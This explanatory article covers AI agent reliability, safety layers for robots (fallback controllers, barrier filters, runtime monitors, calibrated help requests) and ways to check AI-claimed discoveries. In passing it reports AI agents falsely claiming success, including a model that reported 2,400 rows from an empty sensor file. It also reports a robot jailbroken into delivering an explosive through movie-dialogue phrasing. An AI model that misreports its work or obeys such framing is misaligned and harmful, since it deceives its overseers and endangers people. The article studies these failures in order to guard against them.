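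Developers can reduce the incentive by checking the result, such as whether the cup is in the sink, instead of the agent's report. They can also give some credit for an honest report of failure. In the example above, that credit would have to exceed 0.5 points, because a false claim earns 0.5 on average. But too much credit would teach the agent to give up on tasks it could have completed.

### Will more capable models solve the problem?

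One objection to measuring reliability separately is that it becomes redundant once a system is capable enough. For consistency, this must eventually be true. If an agent's average success rate is a, its outcome consistency score is at least (2a − 1)², and its average chance of succeeding in all of k independent runs is at least a^k:

| Average success | Lowest possible outcome consistency | Lowest possible pass^8 |
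|---|---|---|
| 75% | 0.25 | 10% |
| 90% | 0.64 | 43% |
| 99% | 0.96 | 92% |
| 99.9% | 0.996 | 99% |

It is unclear whether agents will reach such success rates in actual use. Rabanser and colleagues argue that improving capability is not enough, because reliability has lagged behind accuracy. Calibration and safety have improved more, which they take as a sign that developers worked on these qualities deliberately. A high success rate also doesn't limit the harm from the remaining failures.

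Some of their findings support the objection. Models that reason step by step were generally more reliable than those that did not, and larger models generally had better calibration, robustness and safety.

Greater capability alone cannot make a model completely truthful. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* notes that accuracy will never reach 100%, because some questions have no available answer. A model has to recognise these questions and decline to answer them. OpenAI also rejects the idea that only larger models can avoid hallucinations.

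Bisht and colleagues argue more broadly that, in the natural sciences, a model can't learn from more published successes what it would have learned from failed experiments, and that a larger model trained towards consensus would propose the same ideas more fluently. They also think better supporting software won't be enough, and cite a study of more than 25,000 agent runs in which agents ignored evidence in 68% of the records and revised a belief after a refutation in only 26%. The base model accounted for 41.4% of the explained variation in success, compared with 1.5% for the supporting software.

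These last figures weaken the case against relying on more capable models, as well as the case for better software. If the base model matters so much more than the software, a better model might remove many of the failures. The argument about missing knowledge is stronger, because even a more capable model can't learn from an experiment that nobody recorded. But it could run new experiments and learn from those, if it has the equipment and someone records the failures.

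The best evidence for optimism comes from fixed tasks, on which Xiaomi and Generalist report eliminating most of their robots' earlier failures. These gains don't show that the same model has become dependable on tasks its developers did not choose.

Much of the difference probably comes from how quickly and clearly failures become visible. Bisht and colleagues exempt mathematics from their argument because a proof checker can reject a faulty step in seconds. In materials science, a calculation of whether a material is stable can take hours and give only an approximate answer, and trying to make the material can take months and still require expert interpretation. More capable models will probably become dependable first on tasks with fast, clear feedback. Progress is likely to be slower in laboratories where results are ambiguous and in homes where the worst accidents are too rare to provide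 many examples.

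## Making a robot safe when its model is wrong

An engineer installing a robot today has to assume that its policy will sometimes command a wrong movement and its planner will sometimes choose a wrong step. The first protections to add are those that don't require anyone to understand the model.

### Narrow the operating conditions

An engineer can start by removing the situations in which the model is most likely to fail or do harm. At a nut-fitting station, this might mean using one type of nut, bolting the tray to the bench, keeping a lamp on and putting a fence around the arm. The fixed tray and lamp keep the scene close to the training data, and the fence keeps people away from the arm in case the model still makes errors.

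Where people have to come close, lower speed helps more than one might expect, because both the energy of an impact and the braking distance grow with the square of the speed:

impact energy = ½ × mass × speed²

braking distance = speed² / (2 × deceleration)

Suppose the moving part of a robot arm has a mass of 10 kg and brakes at 2 m/s². Slowing it from 1 m/s to 0.25 m/s reduces its impact energy from 5 joules to 0.3 joules and its stopping distance from 25 cm to 1.6 cm.

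Limiting a robot's speed reduces its output. If an arm spends 30 seconds of a 76-second cycle moving at 1 m/s, slowing it to 0.25 m/s lengthens the cycle to 166 seconds, and the station holds up the line. Limiting its force can also rule out some tasks, because an arm too weak to hurt anybody may be too weak to press a stiff part into place.

Restrictions also protect only while they are met. A switch on the gate can cut the power when someone opens it, but if a colleague swaps the tray for a different type, the policy will keep running outside its approved conditions unless a sensor checks the tray. Low speed doesn't make every tool harmless either, since a slow-moving knife can still cut someone.

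### A simple controller in reserve

The next measure is a separate layer between the model and the motors. One established design, the Simplex architecture, pairs a complicated controller with a much simpler one that engineers have verified. Here the complicated controller is the learned policy, which normally drives the arm. Many times a second, a small program checks whether the simple controller could still bring the arm to a safe state if it took over immediately. The program switches to the simple controller before the arm reaches a state from which that controller couldn't make it safe.

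Suppose that the arm can move at up to 0.8 m/s, brakes at 2 m/s² and must stay 10 cm away from a worker's hand, which is resting on the bench. The program checks the distance every 0.05 seconds. The latest safe point to switch is then:

required gap + travel between checks + braking distance = 0.10 + 0.04 + 0.16 = 0.30 m

The engineer has to verify the distance sensor, the switch and the braking controller, but not the policy's billions of parameters. If the policy commands the arm to move into a person's hand, these three components stop the arm 10 cm short.

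The design depends on having a safe state to switch to. A walking robot's fallback controller has to keep the machine upright or lower it to the floor, so it is harder to verify than a brake. The design also catches only the dangers that the program checks for, so it won't detect that the arm has picked up the wrong part. Each unnecessary switch interrupts the work.

### Control barrier functions

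A fallback controller takes over completely. A *control barrier function* allows a gentler intervention, in which a filter changes the policy's command only as much as safety requires. The engineer defines a quantity h that measures the safety margin. It is positive when the robot is safe and zero at the boundary. The filter then permits only commands that satisfy this inequality:

dh/dt ≥ −α × h

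The left side is the rate at which the margin h changes, and α is a positive number that the engineer chooses. The margin can shrink quickly when it is large, but the permitted rate of shrinking falls to zero as h does, so the margin never becomes negative.

For the arm in the example, a sensible margin is the distance d to the hand, minus the 10 cm gap, minus the braking distance at the current speed v:

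h = d − 0.10 − v² / (2 × 2)

If a is the arm's acceleration towards the hand, this margin changes at a rate of −v − v × a / 2. Putting that into the inequality and solving for a gives the highest acceleration the filter will allow:

a ≤ 2 × (α × h / v − 1)

With α at 2 per second and the arm moving at 0.8 m/s, the limits are:

| Distance to the hand | Margin h | Highest permitted acceleration |
|---|---|---|
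| 0.90 m | 0.64 m | +1.2 m/s² (the arm may speed up) |
| 0.50 m | 0.24 m | −0.8 m/s² (it must brake gently) |
| 0.26 m | 0 | −2 m/s² (it must brake fully) |

Suppose the policy commands an acceleration of 1 m/s². At 0.90 m, the filter passes the command unchanged. At 0.50 m, it substitutes the closest permitted value, which is gentle braking. Because h already subtracts the braking distance, the filter never needs harder braking than the arm can provide. A smaller α would make the arm slow down earlier, so it would take longer to move but leave more room for errors in the distance measurement.

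*Your Model Already Knows* (2026) describes such filters as quick to compute and notes that engineers have used them on many kinds of machine. They also don't require retraining the VLA model. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) cites AEGIS, which treats collision avoidance as a geometric problem and solves it inside the fast control loop, where there is no time to interpret language.

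The mathematical guarantee depends on the accuracy of the measurements behind it. If the camera places the hand 20 cm too far away, the filter will keep a safe distance from the wrong point. A moving hand is even harder to protect, because the filter can stop the arm or pull it back but can't stop a person from walking into it.

Results from simulation fall well short of a guarantee. *Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models via Constrained Flow Matching* (2026) builds barrier constraints into how a VLA model generates movements, instead of correcting one finished command at a time. On the SafeLIBERO benchmark, this method avoided collisions in 82.81% of cases and completed the task in 81.62%. It did better than both the unprotected model and a filter that corrected single commands, but it still collided in about one case in six. A robot near people would therefore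 still need a protective stop that works independently of the model.

### Why a distance limit can't recognise bleach

A barrier function requires a quantity that sensors can measure, such as distance, speed or force. Suppose a cleaning robot has to pour water into a bucket that contains acid, and a bottle of bleach stands next to the bottle of water. Pouring from either bottle takes the same movement at the same speed, so the margin h is the same, even though bleach would react with the acid and release chlorine gas.

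The University of Pennsylvania GRASP Lab's *What it will take to make AI-enabled robots safer* (2026) makes the same point with hot water, which is safe for a robot to pour into a mug but not onto somebody's hand. It also reports that people got an AI-controlled robot to deliver an explosive device by phrasing their instructions as movie dialogue. A speed limit would not have prevented this, because the robot could have carried the device slowly and without touching anyone.

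An engineer can turn some safety rules that depend on what an object is into limits on where the robot may move it. If a vision model labels a bottle as bleach, the software can draw a forbidden zone around the acid and keep the bottle out of it. *Your Model Already Knows* cites work by Brunke and colleagues that uses barrier functions to enforce such semantic rules. The software will enforce the zone reliably, but the label comes from a model that may be wrong, especially if someone has refilled the bottle with something else. Keeping bleach out of the robot's reach is cheaper and protects better.

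The GRASP Lab article recommends several lines of defence: explicit rules in the model's instructions, checks at several stages of the system, and training data about safe and unsafe actions. Together, these layers give less protection if they fail on the same occasions.

### Rules taken from a safety standard

Somebody also has to choose the numbers in these limits. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Guided Safety Agent for Edge Robotics with an ISO-Compliant Perception-Compute-Control Architecture*, used a language model to help turn ISO 13849-1 into a formula that software can check. The language model works only at the design stage, and engineers are meant to verify its output. While the robot runs, ordinary software applies the finished rule:

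required distance = highest closing speed × signal delay + 1.5 × braking distance

The robot arm stops if a person comes closer than a fixed minimum distance, and slows down if the person is in a warning zone beyond that. Otherwise it runs at full speed, so it loses time only when somebody is near.

Huang and colleagues ran the rule on two small computers that monitor the scene independently and check each other for faults. Over 10,000 cycles in three scenes, the delay from camera to decision averaged 35 to 40 milliseconds, with a maximum of 58. When they simulated a frozen AI processor, the system detected the fault in 2 milliseconds. Some faults required a restart of about 40 seconds, during which the second computer kept monitoring the scene.

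The formula itself shows why an engineer has to check what the language model produces. Suppose that an arm moves at 1 m/s towards a person who is walking towards it at 1.6 m/s, and that it needs 25 cm and half a second to stop. The rule gives:

2.6 × 0.058 + 1.5 × 0.25 ≈ 0.53 m

But in the half second that the arm is braking, the person walks another 80 cm. To stop before contact, the system needs:

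2.6 × 0.058 + 0.25 + 0.80 ≈ 1.20 m

At 0.53 m, the person and the arm would collide while the arm was still moving at about 0.7 m/s. ISO's rules for robots that share space with people account for the distance a person covers while the robot stops.

The timing test of 10,000 cycles can't rule out that about three in 10,000 take longer than 58 milliseconds, which would be one every two minutes at this pace. Huang and colleagues measured how fast the system responds, but not how often it overlooks a person. Two computers that run the same neural network will probably overlook the same person. The team describes the design as a path towards performance level d and does not claim certification.

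They also tested whether models could recognise hazards that involve meaning, and the results were too weak for a safety function. The measure was the chance that a model gives an abnormal case a higher warning score than a normal one, so guessing scores 0.5. The averages were 0.68 for unusual objects and 0.75 for unusual behaviour, but the score on one set of objects was 0.45.

### Check the plan before the robot moves

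Distance limits act in the last fraction of a second before a collision. Many failures start earlier, when the planner chooses steps that can't work together. SayCan evaluates one step at a time, so it may start a sequence that it can't finish.

Lin, Agia and colleagues (2023), in *Text2Motion*, built a planner that tests the whole sequence first. In one of their examples, a robot has to use a hook to pull a blue box within reach, pick up the box and put it on a rack. The planner has to choose a grip on the hook that will also suit the pull. Suppose that the estimated chances of success are:

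grip in the middle: 0.98 (picking up the hook) × 0.20 (pulling the box) ≈ 0.20

grip at the end: 0.90 (picking up the hook) × 0.90 (pulling the box) = 0.81

A planner that evaluates only the next step would grip the middle, but gripping the end is four times as likely to bring the box within reach.

Text2Motion works as follows:

1. The language model translates the instruction into conditions that software can check, such as "the blue box is on the rack".
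2. It proposes several complete sequences of skills.
3. For each sequence, learned models predict the scene after every step. The software adjusts the grips and positions to maximise the product of the steps' success probabilities.
4. The software rejects sequences that contain a step unlike those in the training data. It recognises such a step when several copies of the success estimator disagree strongly about it.
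5. If a remaining sequence leads to a scene that meets the conditions, the robot carries out the one with the highest probability. If none does, the planner adds the best single next step and tries again from there.

Lin and colleagues tested this in simulation on six kinds of tabletop task, with ten layouts each. Text2Motion succeeded in 82% of trials, compared with 13% for the earlier planners, which included a version of SayCan. The earlier planners often completed between half and four-fifths of the intermediate goals, but then got stuck because of a choice they made at the beginning. Because there were only 60 trials, Text2Motion's true success rate on such tasks could be anywhere from about 70% to 90%.

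The check catches impossible orders, unreachable objects and plans that stop too early. It misses anything the prediction models get wrong, and it works only if the software has a record of every relevant object and its position. If a toy rolls under the table halfway through, the plan doesn't account for it. The check also takes time, since each query to the language model took 2 to 10 seconds.

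A feasible plan can still be harmful. For example, a plan to take away a person's cane would pass all five steps. But a plan that exists before the robot moves can also be checked against safety rules. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* describes RoboGuard, in which a language model translates ordinary-language rules, such as "Never leave the stove on when nobody is in the kitchen", into temporal logic, a formal language for statements about order and time. Software can apply the translated rule exactly, but if the translation is wrong, it would enforce the wrong rule.

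### Notice failure while it happens

A robot can fail even with a good plan, for example when its gripper slips. A *runtime monitor* is software that watches a system at work and raises an alarm when the system seems to be failing. Agia and colleagues introduced one called Sentinel in *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (2024). It combines two monitors because some failing robots behave erratically, while others steadily do the wrong thing.

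The first monitor checks for erratic behaviour. Many policies, like π0.7, execute only the first part of each predicted run of movements, so consecutive predictions overlap. If a policy predicts 16 movements and executes eight, the last eight of the old prediction cover the same moments as the first eight of the new one. If these repeatedly differ by a lot, the policy is behaving erratically. But a policy may also have two good options, such as passing an obstacle on the left or the right, so single samples can differ even when the policy is consistent. The monitor therefore draws many samples from each prediction and compares the two distributions. It adds up the differences over the rollout and raises an alarm when the total exceeds a threshold.

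The second monitor is a vision-language model that checks for lack of progress. It uses the video so far, the task description, the time elapsed and the time limit to classify the attempt as on track or failing. It can catch a robot that steadily puts a cover in the wrong place.

The table compares the monitors in two simulated tasks and one with a real robot. The policy failed mostly by behaving erratically in the box task and mostly by not making progress in the cover task.

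| Task | Monitor | Failures caught | False alarms among successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closing a box | Consistency | 99% | 6% |
| | Vision-language model | 77% | 9% |
| | Both | 100% | 13% |
| Covering an object | Consistency | 12% | 7% |
| | Vision-language model | 85% | 7% |
| | Both | 88% | 11% |
| Pushing a chair (real robot) | Consistency | 80% | 10% |
| | Vision-language model | 90% | 0% |
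| | Both | 100% | 10% |

The results for the cover show why one monitor isn't enough. The consistency monitor missed almost nine in ten failures there, because the policy was consistently wrong. The results for the chair come from only ten failures and ten successes, so catching all ten failures is compatible with a true detection rate as low as 74%.

The rate of false alarms depended heavily on both the vision-language model and the task. Given the same basic video prompt, GPT-4o raised false alarms in 9% of successful attempts to close the box and 95% of successful attempts to cover the object. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so in 65% and 16%, respectively. These models are from 2024 and newer ones should do better, but a buyer still has to test the monitor on their own task.

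Sentinel is also too slow to prevent an injury from a fast blow. It detects failures as they occur and does not predict them. In the chair test, it took 9.6 seconds on average to detect a failure, and Agia reports that GPT-4o took 14 seconds on average to answer a query about a video. Sentinel can still stop a robot that is wasting time or about to spoil more parts.

### Set the alarm threshold

The consistency monitor needs a threshold, and *conformal prediction* supplies one. It uses past cases to set a threshold with a known error rate, provided that new cases resemble the old ones. Suppose that a factory has recorded 50 successful rollouts and will accept false alarms in at most 5% of future successes. The procedure is:

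1. Compute the total inconsistency score of each of the 50 rollouts.
2. Sort the scores from smallest to largest.
3. Calculate the position of the threshold, rounding up: (50 + 1) × 0.95 = 48.45, which becomes 49.
4. Use the 49th smallest score as the threshold, and raise an alarm whenever a new rollout exceeds it.

If the next successful rollout comes from the same conditions as the previous 50, its score is equally likely to fall into any of the 51 positions among their scores. Two of those positions are above the 49th-lowest score, so using that score as the threshold gives a false alarm chance of 2/51, or 3.9%. Using the 48th-lowest would give 3/51, or 5.9%, which is too high.

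By the same calculation, a 5% limit needs at least 19 rollouts and a 1% limit at least 99. The chair test used only ten, so the lowest limit it can guarantee, even using the highest of the ten scores, is 1/11, or 9.1%.

The 3.9% is an average over all the sets of 50 rollouts that the factory might have recorded. The scores in its own set may be unusually low, which would make the threshold too low and cause more false alarms. There is about a 28% chance that the true false-alarm rate is above 5%. Recording more rollouts or setting a higher threshold reduces this risk.

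The guarantee limits false alarms but not missed failures, because the threshold comes only from successful rollouts. A monitor that produced random numbers would also satisfy it, raising false alarms in 3.9% of successes and catching 3.9% of failures. To limit missed failures too, the factory would have to collect failed rollouts, including failures it has not yet seen.

Distribution shift weakens even the limit on false alarms. In the box test, some of the alternative monitors compared new camera images with old ones. With familiar boxes, these monitors raised false alarms in about 5% of successful attempts. When the testers changed the size of the box, these monitors raised false alarms in every successful attempt because the images looked unfamiliar. The consistency monitor kept its false alarm rate at 7%, but the proof did not guarantee this.

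Even a 5% false-alarm rate can be a burden. At the nut-fitting station, with 379 cycles per shift and a 98% success rate, a monitor that catches 90% of failures would raise about seven correct alarms and 19 false ones per shift. Workers who find nothing wrong about three times out of four may start to ignore the alarm.

### Ask before acting

Sometimes the robot lacks information that only a person has. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) introduced calibrated requests for help to robots with language-model planners, using a method called KnowNo. In one example, a robot is told to "place the bowl in the microwave" when a plastic bowl and a metal bowl are on the counter. The metal one could damage the microwave or start a fire.

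KnowNo has the language model write four possible next steps and adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here". The model then answers a multiple-choice question about which option is right, and the software reads the probability the model assigns to each option's letter and keeps every option above a threshold. If one option remains, the robot carries it out, and if several remain, it asks the person to choose. Suppose the threshold is 0.20 and the model gives the plastic bowl 0.55 and the metal bowl 0.38. Both are above the threshold, so the robot asks which bowl the person means.

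The threshold again comes from conformal prediction, this time with 400 examples for which people had marked the right answer. Marking them took about an hour and a half for single decisions and four hours for tasks with several steps. For these longer tasks, KnowNo uses the model's lowest confidence in a correct step anywhere in the sequence, so that the guarantee applies to the whole plan. Ren and colleagues also made the threshold stricter, so that the target holds for 99% of the sets of examples they might have drawn.

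| Test on real robots | Target | Right plan | Task completed | Trials in which the robot asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting food, with KnowNo | 75% | 76% | 74% | 92% |
| Sorting food, without help | none | 41% | 38% | 0% |
| Kitchen tasks, with KnowNo | 85% | 87% | 76% | 67% |
| Kitchen tasks, without help | none | 62% | 51% | 0% |

The plans met their targets, but the robot completed only 76% of the kitchen tasks. The guarantee assumes that the robot has recognised the objects correctly and can carry out the chosen step, and that the person answers correctly. It doesn't cover failures such as a dropped bowl.

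The main drawback is that the robot interrupts people often. If it asks for help with 67% of requests, a household that gives it 20 such requests a day would have to answer about 13 questions. The testers chose ambiguous instructions, so ordinary requests should lead to fewer questions. The guarantee still holds with a weaker language model, but the robot asks more often. With GPT-3.5, the plans met the 85% target, but the robot would have asked for help in 86% of cases.

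*CoFineLLM* (2025) tries to reduce the number of questions by training the language model itself so that fewer options pass the threshold. It reports smaller sets of options and fewer requests for help than the methods it was compared with. The calibration examples still have to resemble the requests the robot will get, so a family with unusual habits would need examples of its own.

A robot that asks for help only when its model's calibrated confidence is low won't ask when the model is confidently wrong. If the model gives the metal bowl a probability of 0.97, only one option remains, and the robot puts the bowl in the microwave without asking. Conformal prediction limits how often this happens on average, but a target of 85% allows it in up to 15% of cases. For a mistake that could start a fire, a fixed rule against putting metal in the microwave is better than relying on the robot to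 ask.

### Let a person take over

A person can also take control when the robot is stuck, an option 1X plans to offer for its NEO home robot. Sometimes verbal instructions are enough, as when a person talked π0.7 through loading an air fryer.

Remote takeover handles many failures that no designer expected, because people are good at improvising. But it is too slow for emergencies. If the video arrives 0.3 seconds late and the operator needs 0.7 seconds to react, an arm moving at 0.5 m/s travels half a metre before she can stop it. The robot therefore needs a fallback controller that keeps it safe while it waits for the operator and when the connection fails.

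Staffing limits how far one operator's attention can stretch. Suppose that each robot needs help once an hour for five minutes. One operator could in theory look after 12 robots, but only if they never needed help at the same time. Even with six, the chance that at least one of the other five also needs help is:

1 − (11/12)⁵ ≈ 35%

About a third of requests would have to wait. In a home, the family also has to accept a stranger looking through the robot's cameras.

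### Learn from the corrections

Every takeover also produces a recording of how to recover from a mistake, which developers can use for training, as in DAgger.

In November 2025, Physical Intelligence described Recap, a method that trains a VLA model on demonstrations, the robot's own attempts and corrections by people who take over during an attempt. A second network estimates how likely the robot is to succeed from each situation. Recap uses these estimates to label movements as better or worse than expected, and the VLA model learns to produce the better ones. The company reported that, on some of its hardest tasks, Recap more than doubled the work done per hour and roughly halved the failure rate.

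Halving the failure rate is a large gain for one round of training, but a robot that fails 10% of the time would need about eight such rounds to succeed 99.95% of the time. Later rounds will probably achieve less, as later fixes do in ordinary software. Developers can find the remaining mistakes faster by deliberately looking for weak points, as Xiao and colleagues did in 2026 when they chose new training examples for π0.5.

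Corrections can teach a robot only about mistakes somebody has seen, and when an operator steps in early, nobody learns what the robot would have done next.

Retraining also produces a new policy, so the old test results no longer apply. A factory that needs 99.95% reliability would have to repeat its 6,000 failure-free cycles after each update. The barrier filter and the braking controller don't depend on how the policy works, so the engineer can leave them unchanged. Their tests remain valid as long as the arm, its load, its sensors and its top speed stay the same.

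## Checking what a model claims to have discovered

Someone has to check a scientific claim before other people build on it, because nothing can stop a false claim the way a brake can stop a robot arm after its policy outputs a wrong movement. The available checks test different things, and the table lists them from strongest to weakest.

| Check | What a pass establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
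| Formal proof | The formal statement follows from the axioms | Whether it is the intended statement, and whether it is new |
| Independent experiment | The effect appears again with other people, materials and instruments | Why it happens, and whether it happens elsewhere |
| Re-execution | The reported numbers come from the stated data and code | Whether the data are sound |
| Source check | The cited work exists and supports the claim | Whether the cited work is right |
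| Review by another model | That model found no error | Errors that both models miss |
| The author model's own confidence | Very little, until someone has compared it with results | Almost everything |

### What Lean checks

Lean is the language in which Epoch AI's test required proofs of Erdős problems. Checking a proof in Lean takes four steps:

1. Someone writes the theorem as a formal statement, built from definitions that Lean can read.
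2. A person or a model writes a proof from rules and theorems that Lean already accepts.
3. Lean turns the proof into elementary steps. Its *kernel*, a small program that users have to trust, accepts a step only if a fixed rule permits it.
4. The user confirms that the proof adds no axioms of its own and never uses "sorry", the keyword that lets an author skip a step.

Lean's kernel checks the proof itself, regardless of how the model found it or how well the model writes. But it can't check whether the formal statement is the one that people care about. For example, Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. If the formal statement omits "positive", then 0³ + 1³ = 1³ refutes it. Lean would accept this refutation, which is correct but doesn't refute Fermat's theorem.

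Even careful people often make such slips. For *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026), mathematicians wrote 50 formal statements by hand, reviewed them, and then had Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol look for mismatches. The models found mistakes in 11 of the 50, which the team fixed before release. In seven other cases the published theorem was false as written, usually because it lacked a trivial assumption. FormalConjectures, a collection of 3,604 statements, had accepted 511 corrections to formal statements by October 2026.

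A reader can catch many of these mistakes by testing the definitions on easy cases, for example by checking that the formal version of "prime" accepts 2 and rejects 4. Looking for trivial solutions also helps, such as those to Fermat's equation in which a variable is zero.

Lean's approval doesn't extend to a written proof that accompanies the code. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, give a simple example. The theorem says that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. Their deliberately wrong proof factors the expression incorrectly:

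wrong: (x − 1) × (x + 1)²

right: (x − 1)² × (x + 1)

At x = 0, the wrong factorization gives −1, although the expression equals 1. When a user asked GPT-6 Astra to translate the wrong proof into Lean, the model used the right factors, and Lean accepted the result. The theorem is true, but the written proof still has the wrong factors.

Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's September 2026 proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. The proof is meant to show that a solution can break down in finite time when a force acts on the fluid. In one lemma, the written bound uses four extra derivatives of a function, while the closest Lean theorem uses five and is therefore weaker. Another bound differs in both its content and its proof. Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that the written proof is wrong. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's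 approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks that the Lean code contains a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs.

Better software can't fully close this gap. Bastounis and colleagues argue that a faithful translation would have to resolve the ambiguities in mathematical prose, and that no program can always do so. *Unit* (2026) proposes a more modest aid that lets a reader compare the named definitions and lemmas in the two versions. This comparison can expose a mismatch but can't prove that the versions agree.

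As proofs get longer, they become harder to understand, even when a computer can check them. On 20 November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. According to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, the proof consists of a short explanatory note and reportedly about 17 million lines of Lean. To check the theorem, mathematicians have to compare the formal statement and its definitions with the hypothesis, look for added axioms and run Lean themselves. They can do this without reading all those lines, but it would not tell them why the hypothesis is true.

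Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster announced another proof the same day, about the Navier–Stokes equations without an outside force. It comes with about 600,000 lines of Lean, but part of the argument is numerical. They had not released that part when the *Notes* appeared, so nobody else could check the whole proof.

Some discoveries are much easier to check. In July 2026, Alpöge announced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture that he had found with Claude Fable 5. Roughly, the conjecture is that a map made of polynomials can't send two points to the same place if it stretches volume by the same factor everywhere. To check a counterexample, one computes the stretching factor to confirm that it is constant, then puts in two points to confirm that they land in the same place. Others verified Alpöge's counterexample with a proof assistant within a day.

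### What happened to the 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. The company had posed about 4,000 problems, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. About 42% of the main results came with Lean proofs, as Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports. OpenAI described the manuscripts as raw research data and warned that results without a Lean proof might contain errors.

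OpenAI withdrew three of its 722 manuscripts a day after releasing them. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). OpenAI also revised 14 others, repairing proofs, correcting statements and clarifying assumptions. Infobae credits outside experts with finding the sign error, while Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports OpenAI's statement that an internal audit found the problems.

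These 17 manuscripts are 2.4% of the release, but this isn't an error rate, because nobody could have read the rest in a day. The *Notes* describes how OSVerify, a checking agent that its author helped to build, examined 11 of the release's manuscripts and, in each, reported mistakes that OpenAI's own model had overlooked. If these reports are right and the 11 were a random sample, probably at least about three-quarters of all the manuscripts contain a mistake. But the sample may not have been random, and a theorem can be true even if its proof contains a mistake.

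Other outside reviews also cover only small parts of the release. Xie (2026) examined 38 of the 372 families in *What the Machine Invented*, mainly to extract reusable ideas, and calls his judgments of their novelty provisional. Epoch AI's list of solved Erdős problems includes results from the release. International Business Times reports that the independent group of mathematicians OpenAI consulted has not endorsed the findings. Infobae reports that Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expects most results to be right or repairable and some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He worries mainly about the results without Lean proofs.

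Even a mathematician who has time may be unable to check some of these manuscripts. *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (Information Age, 2026) reports that one senior mathematician found a paper on one of his favourite problems unintelligible. Sometimes the proof is not available to read. On 26 October, OpenAI announced that its model had proved the existence of Yang–Mills theory, a framework behind much of particle physics. Hindustan Times reports that OpenAI has kept the 1,147-page proof private while five physicists decide what to do with it.

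A Lean proof also doesn't show who deserves credit, since an old theorem passes as easily as a new one. OpenAI's ten results of August 2026 all had Lean proofs, and the company took responsibility for their correctness in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. But according to the *Notes*, researchers in the field raised the possibility that key ideas came from their own unpublished work. The experts in Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* object to how OpenAI treated other people's work. Establishing novelty requires searching the literature and asking specialists, which took Feng and colleagues longer than checking Aletheia's proofs.

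### Repeat the experiment

The strongest check on a claim about the physical world is a new experiment by people independent of the first one. No proof can show, for example, that a cheaper solvent gives the same yield.

To check the solvent, a second chemist would make up fresh reagents and follow the written procedure without help from the agent. She would run the old solvent on the same day as a *control*, so that a warm room or a degraded catalyst affects both solvents alike. A run without the catalyst would show whether the analyser reports a product when there shouldn't be any. Someone would also replace the labels on the vials with codes, so that whoever reads the results doesn't know which solvent is which. This *blinded assessment* is also useful when a model interprets the charts, because telling it which sample should succeed may influence its reading.

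The second experiment also has to be large enough. Suppose the yields of repeated runs scatter with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, and the chemist does six runs with each solvent:

margin of error ≈ 2.2 × 3 × √(1/6 + 1/6) ≈ 4 percentage points

If the new solvent's yield is measured at 3 points lower, the true difference could be anything from a loss of 7 points to a gain of 1, so this result doesn't confirm the agent's hypothesis that the yields lie within five points of each other. With 24 runs per solvent, the margin of error falls to about 1.7 points, and the same result would confirm the hypothesis.

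Repeating a measurement can't remove an error that is the same every time. If a new solvent absorbs light at the wavelength the analyser uses to measure the product, every run will give too high a yield. An automated laboratory can repeat the measurement hundreds of times and report a very small margin of error around a wrong number. The error is harder to notice if the same model both chooses the experiment and interprets the result, because it may make the same assumption twice.

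This was one of the issues in a dispute over the A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, California. Szymanski and colleagues reported in *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (2023) that the lab had made 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days. Computer calculations had predicted that the targets would be stable. Robots mixed and heated powders, and software identified the products from how they scattered X-rays.

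In *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (2024), Leeman and colleagues reanalysed the laboratory's products and concluded that it had discovered no new materials. They found the automated X-ray analysis unreliable. They also noted that the predictions gave each element its own positions in the crystal, whereas elements in real materials often share positions. With shared positions, a target was often a known compound. The software compared the measurements with predicted structures that had no shared positions, so the measurements couldn't properly test the assumption that each element had its own.

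The A-Lab's team defended the work as a demonstration of what an autonomous laboratory can do, and acknowledged that a person could analyse the X-ray data better. The team and its critics were partly judging different claims. A robot that mixes and heats powders around the clock is an achievement even if the compounds it makes are already known. But the claim that the compounds were new needed a separate check by a specialist, who would also compare the X-ray patterns with those of known disordered compounds and use another kind of measurement where the X-ray data were inconclusive.

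### Rerun the analysis

Rerunning an analysis often takes minutes, while a new experiment may take months. A rerun can catch errors introduced between the data and the report, but it can't show that the data are sound.

The simplest test is to run the code on the raw data on a clean computer and see whether it produces the reported numbers. This would have exposed the 2,400 rows that Claude reported from an empty sensor file. SAGE, a research agent described in *One Reflection Is Not Enough* (Ma, Chu and colleagues, 2026), does part of this automatically. It compares the numbers in the report's tables with a register of measured results and blanks out any that it can't match. Ma and colleagues point out that this doesn't verify the prose, so a report could still name the wrong dataset or statistical test.

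The next test is to change things that shouldn't matter. Many programs start from a *seed*, a number that determines their random choices. If one model beats another by half a percentage point with one seed, but scores vary by a whole point between seeds, the difference may be luck. The same test applies to choices in the analysis. Three ways to treat outliers, two statistical tests and four time windows give 24 possible analyses. A result that appears in 22 of them is much more believable than one that appears only in the analysis the agent reported.

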